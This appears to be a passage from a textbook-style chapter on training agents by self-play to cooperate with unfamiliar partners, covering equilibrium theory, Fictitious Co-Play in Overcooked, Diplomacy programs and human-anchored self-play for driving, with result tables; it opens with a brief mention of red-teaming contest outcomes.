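*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports near-100% attack success rates across models in an earlier competition in 2025. Its scenarios differed from those in the current competition, so comparing the two sets of results would not measure progress. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the current competition began in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. Matt Fredrikson, who heads the company that runs it, says that in 2024 skilled participants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. Developers have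 since made their models much more robust, and fewer people are now able and willing to attack them. If success rates fall in future competitions, a shortage of skilled attackers could be part of the reason.

### Why an equilibrium does not protect a partner

The safety of equilibrium strategies in two-player zero-sum games, described earlier, does not extend to partners. Suppose that strategies σ₁ and σ₂ are in equilibrium, and the second player switches to some other strategy b. By the definition of equilibrium, the switch can't raise the second player's payoff:

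u₂(σ₁, b) ≤ u₂(σ₁, σ₂).

In a zero-sum game u₁ = −u₂, so the first player's payoff can't fall:

u₁(σ₁, b) ≥ u₁(σ₁, σ₂).

An unfamiliar opponent can only help. If the players are partners who share the same payoff, then u₁ = u₂, and the same condition gives the opposite result:

u₁(σ₁, b) ≤ u₁(σ₁, σ₂).

An unfamiliar partner can now only lower the score or leave it unchanged. Driving on the right and driving on the left are both equilibria. A program that learned one of them in self-play would drive perfectly among its copies but crash into people who had learned the other. More self-play would not help, because neither convention is better.

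Many contests lie between these extremes. Games with three or more players can also have several incompatible equilibria, as in the earlier heads-and-tails example.

### Past versions as unskilled partners

One remedy is to train with partners that have learned different conventions. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, did this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn the same reward for every soup they deliver. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

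1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random seed. Save each one at the start of training, when it has reached half its final score, and at the end.
2. Freeze all 96 saved versions and train a new agent to work well with any of them.

The partners' conventions, such as which way to step when two cooks meet, vary by seed, and their skill varies by checkpoint. Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them.

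The table shows the average number of soups a pair delivered per game when the agent worked with partners it had not trained with. The human imitator is a program trained on recordings of people playing. In the last column, the first-stage agents also differed in the size and design of their networks.

| Partner | All three checkpoints | Final checkpoint only | Final checkpoint only, varied networks |
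|---|---|---|---|
| Human imitator | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Leaving out the earlier checkpoints cut the score with the human imitator by more than half. Using varied networks recovered some of the loss, but did not raise the score when the pool included the earlier checkpoints. Removing the checkpoints also shrank the pool from 96 partners to 32, which may account for part of the drop.

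Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online to play with the agents. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other kind of agent, and people preferred it as a partner. Again, the agent did much better when it had trained with earlier checkpoints of its partners than when it had not.

Weak past versions can waste a learner's time in competitive games, as they may have done in Big 2, but their weakness made them useful in the kitchen game. People in the study often stood still, which a skilled self-play agent rarely does, so an agent trained only with skilled partners had little practice working around someone in the way. Early checkpoints behave more like a person who is still learning the game.

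The Fictitious Co-Play agent also did better than one trained with a model of human play, though that model had learned from only a few recorded games per kitchen. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a newer method, GAMMA, that learns to generate new partners from examples of cooperation. It worked better with people than Fictitious Co-Play did, and best when its examples included human games. But agents trained with one set of simulated partners that never used tomatoes did badly with people, with or without GAMMA, so a varied pool of partners helps only if it includes the things people do.

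OpenAI Five is a partial exception. It trained only with copies of itself, but it could also play on the same team as people, which surprised its developers. Testers said they felt supported by the program, but OpenAI did not report how much weaker the mixed teams were than a team of five copies.

### Anchoring self-play to human conventions

The board game Diplomacy is a harder test because players usually need each other's help to advance, but only one can win outright. Seven players compete for control of Europe and move at the same time. In the "no-press" version, they can't send messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

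DORA, a program described in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), learned Diplomacy entirely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. The two-player guarantee doesn't apply to the seven-player version, and there, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), DORA played poorly with any agents other than copies of itself.

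Starting from human play was not enough to prevent this, because further self-play tended to move the program away from human conventions. Two changes made a related program more effective among agents that imitate people: stopping training early, and having a fixed model of human play propose the moves the program considered during training.

Later programs keep human play as an anchor throughout training. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, applied the idea to driving. They first trained a network τ to imitate a small amount of human driving and froze it. They then trained the driving program π by self-play, with a penalty added to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

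loss = self-play loss + λ · Σ_a τ(a | o) · ln[τ(a | o) / π(a | o)].

Here o is what the driver can see, a is an action, and λ sets the strength of the anchor. The sum is zero when the program chooses actions as often as people do, and it grows when the program avoids actions that people often take. Suppose people pass an oncoming car on the right 99% of the time. The sum is zero for a program that does the same, 0.64 for one that picks a side at random, and 4.5 for one that passes on the left 99% of the time. Self-play alone gives no reason to prefer either side, so even a weak anchor can determine which side the program picks. This may explain why the method needs so little human data.

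Cornelisse and colleagues tested the program in 10,000 new scenarios, with all other road users replaying recorded human behaviour. The last column gives the share of scenarios in which the car reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving used for the anchor | Collisions caused by the program (%) | Left the road (%) | Completed safely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
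| 10 minutes | 1.4 | 1.4 | 94.1 |
| 30 minutes | 0.7 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
| 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.1 | 97.6 |

With half an hour of human driving data, the program caused two thirds fewer collisions, but it also left the road more often, so the share of scenarios it completed safely hardly changed. The benefit is clearer in how it drove. It kept larger gaps and gave way more often, and the share of its collisions above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. In the 200 most difficult scenarios, the anchored programs still caused collisions 2.1 to 2.8% of the time.

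Programs trained directly among the recorded drivers had fewer collisions with them, at 0.2 to 0.3%, but caused collisions 0.8 to 1.2% of the time among copies of themselves. Recorded drivers never respond, so they have the same drawback as any other frozen opponent.

Developers still disagree about whether self-play needs human data. *SPACeR* (2025) anchors self-play to a large model of human driving, arguing that a program that only maximises its reward may become unpredictable to people. *TerraZero* (2026) presents a system trained without human demonstrations, and argues that imitation limits a program to the driving in its recordings, while self-play could explore beyond it.
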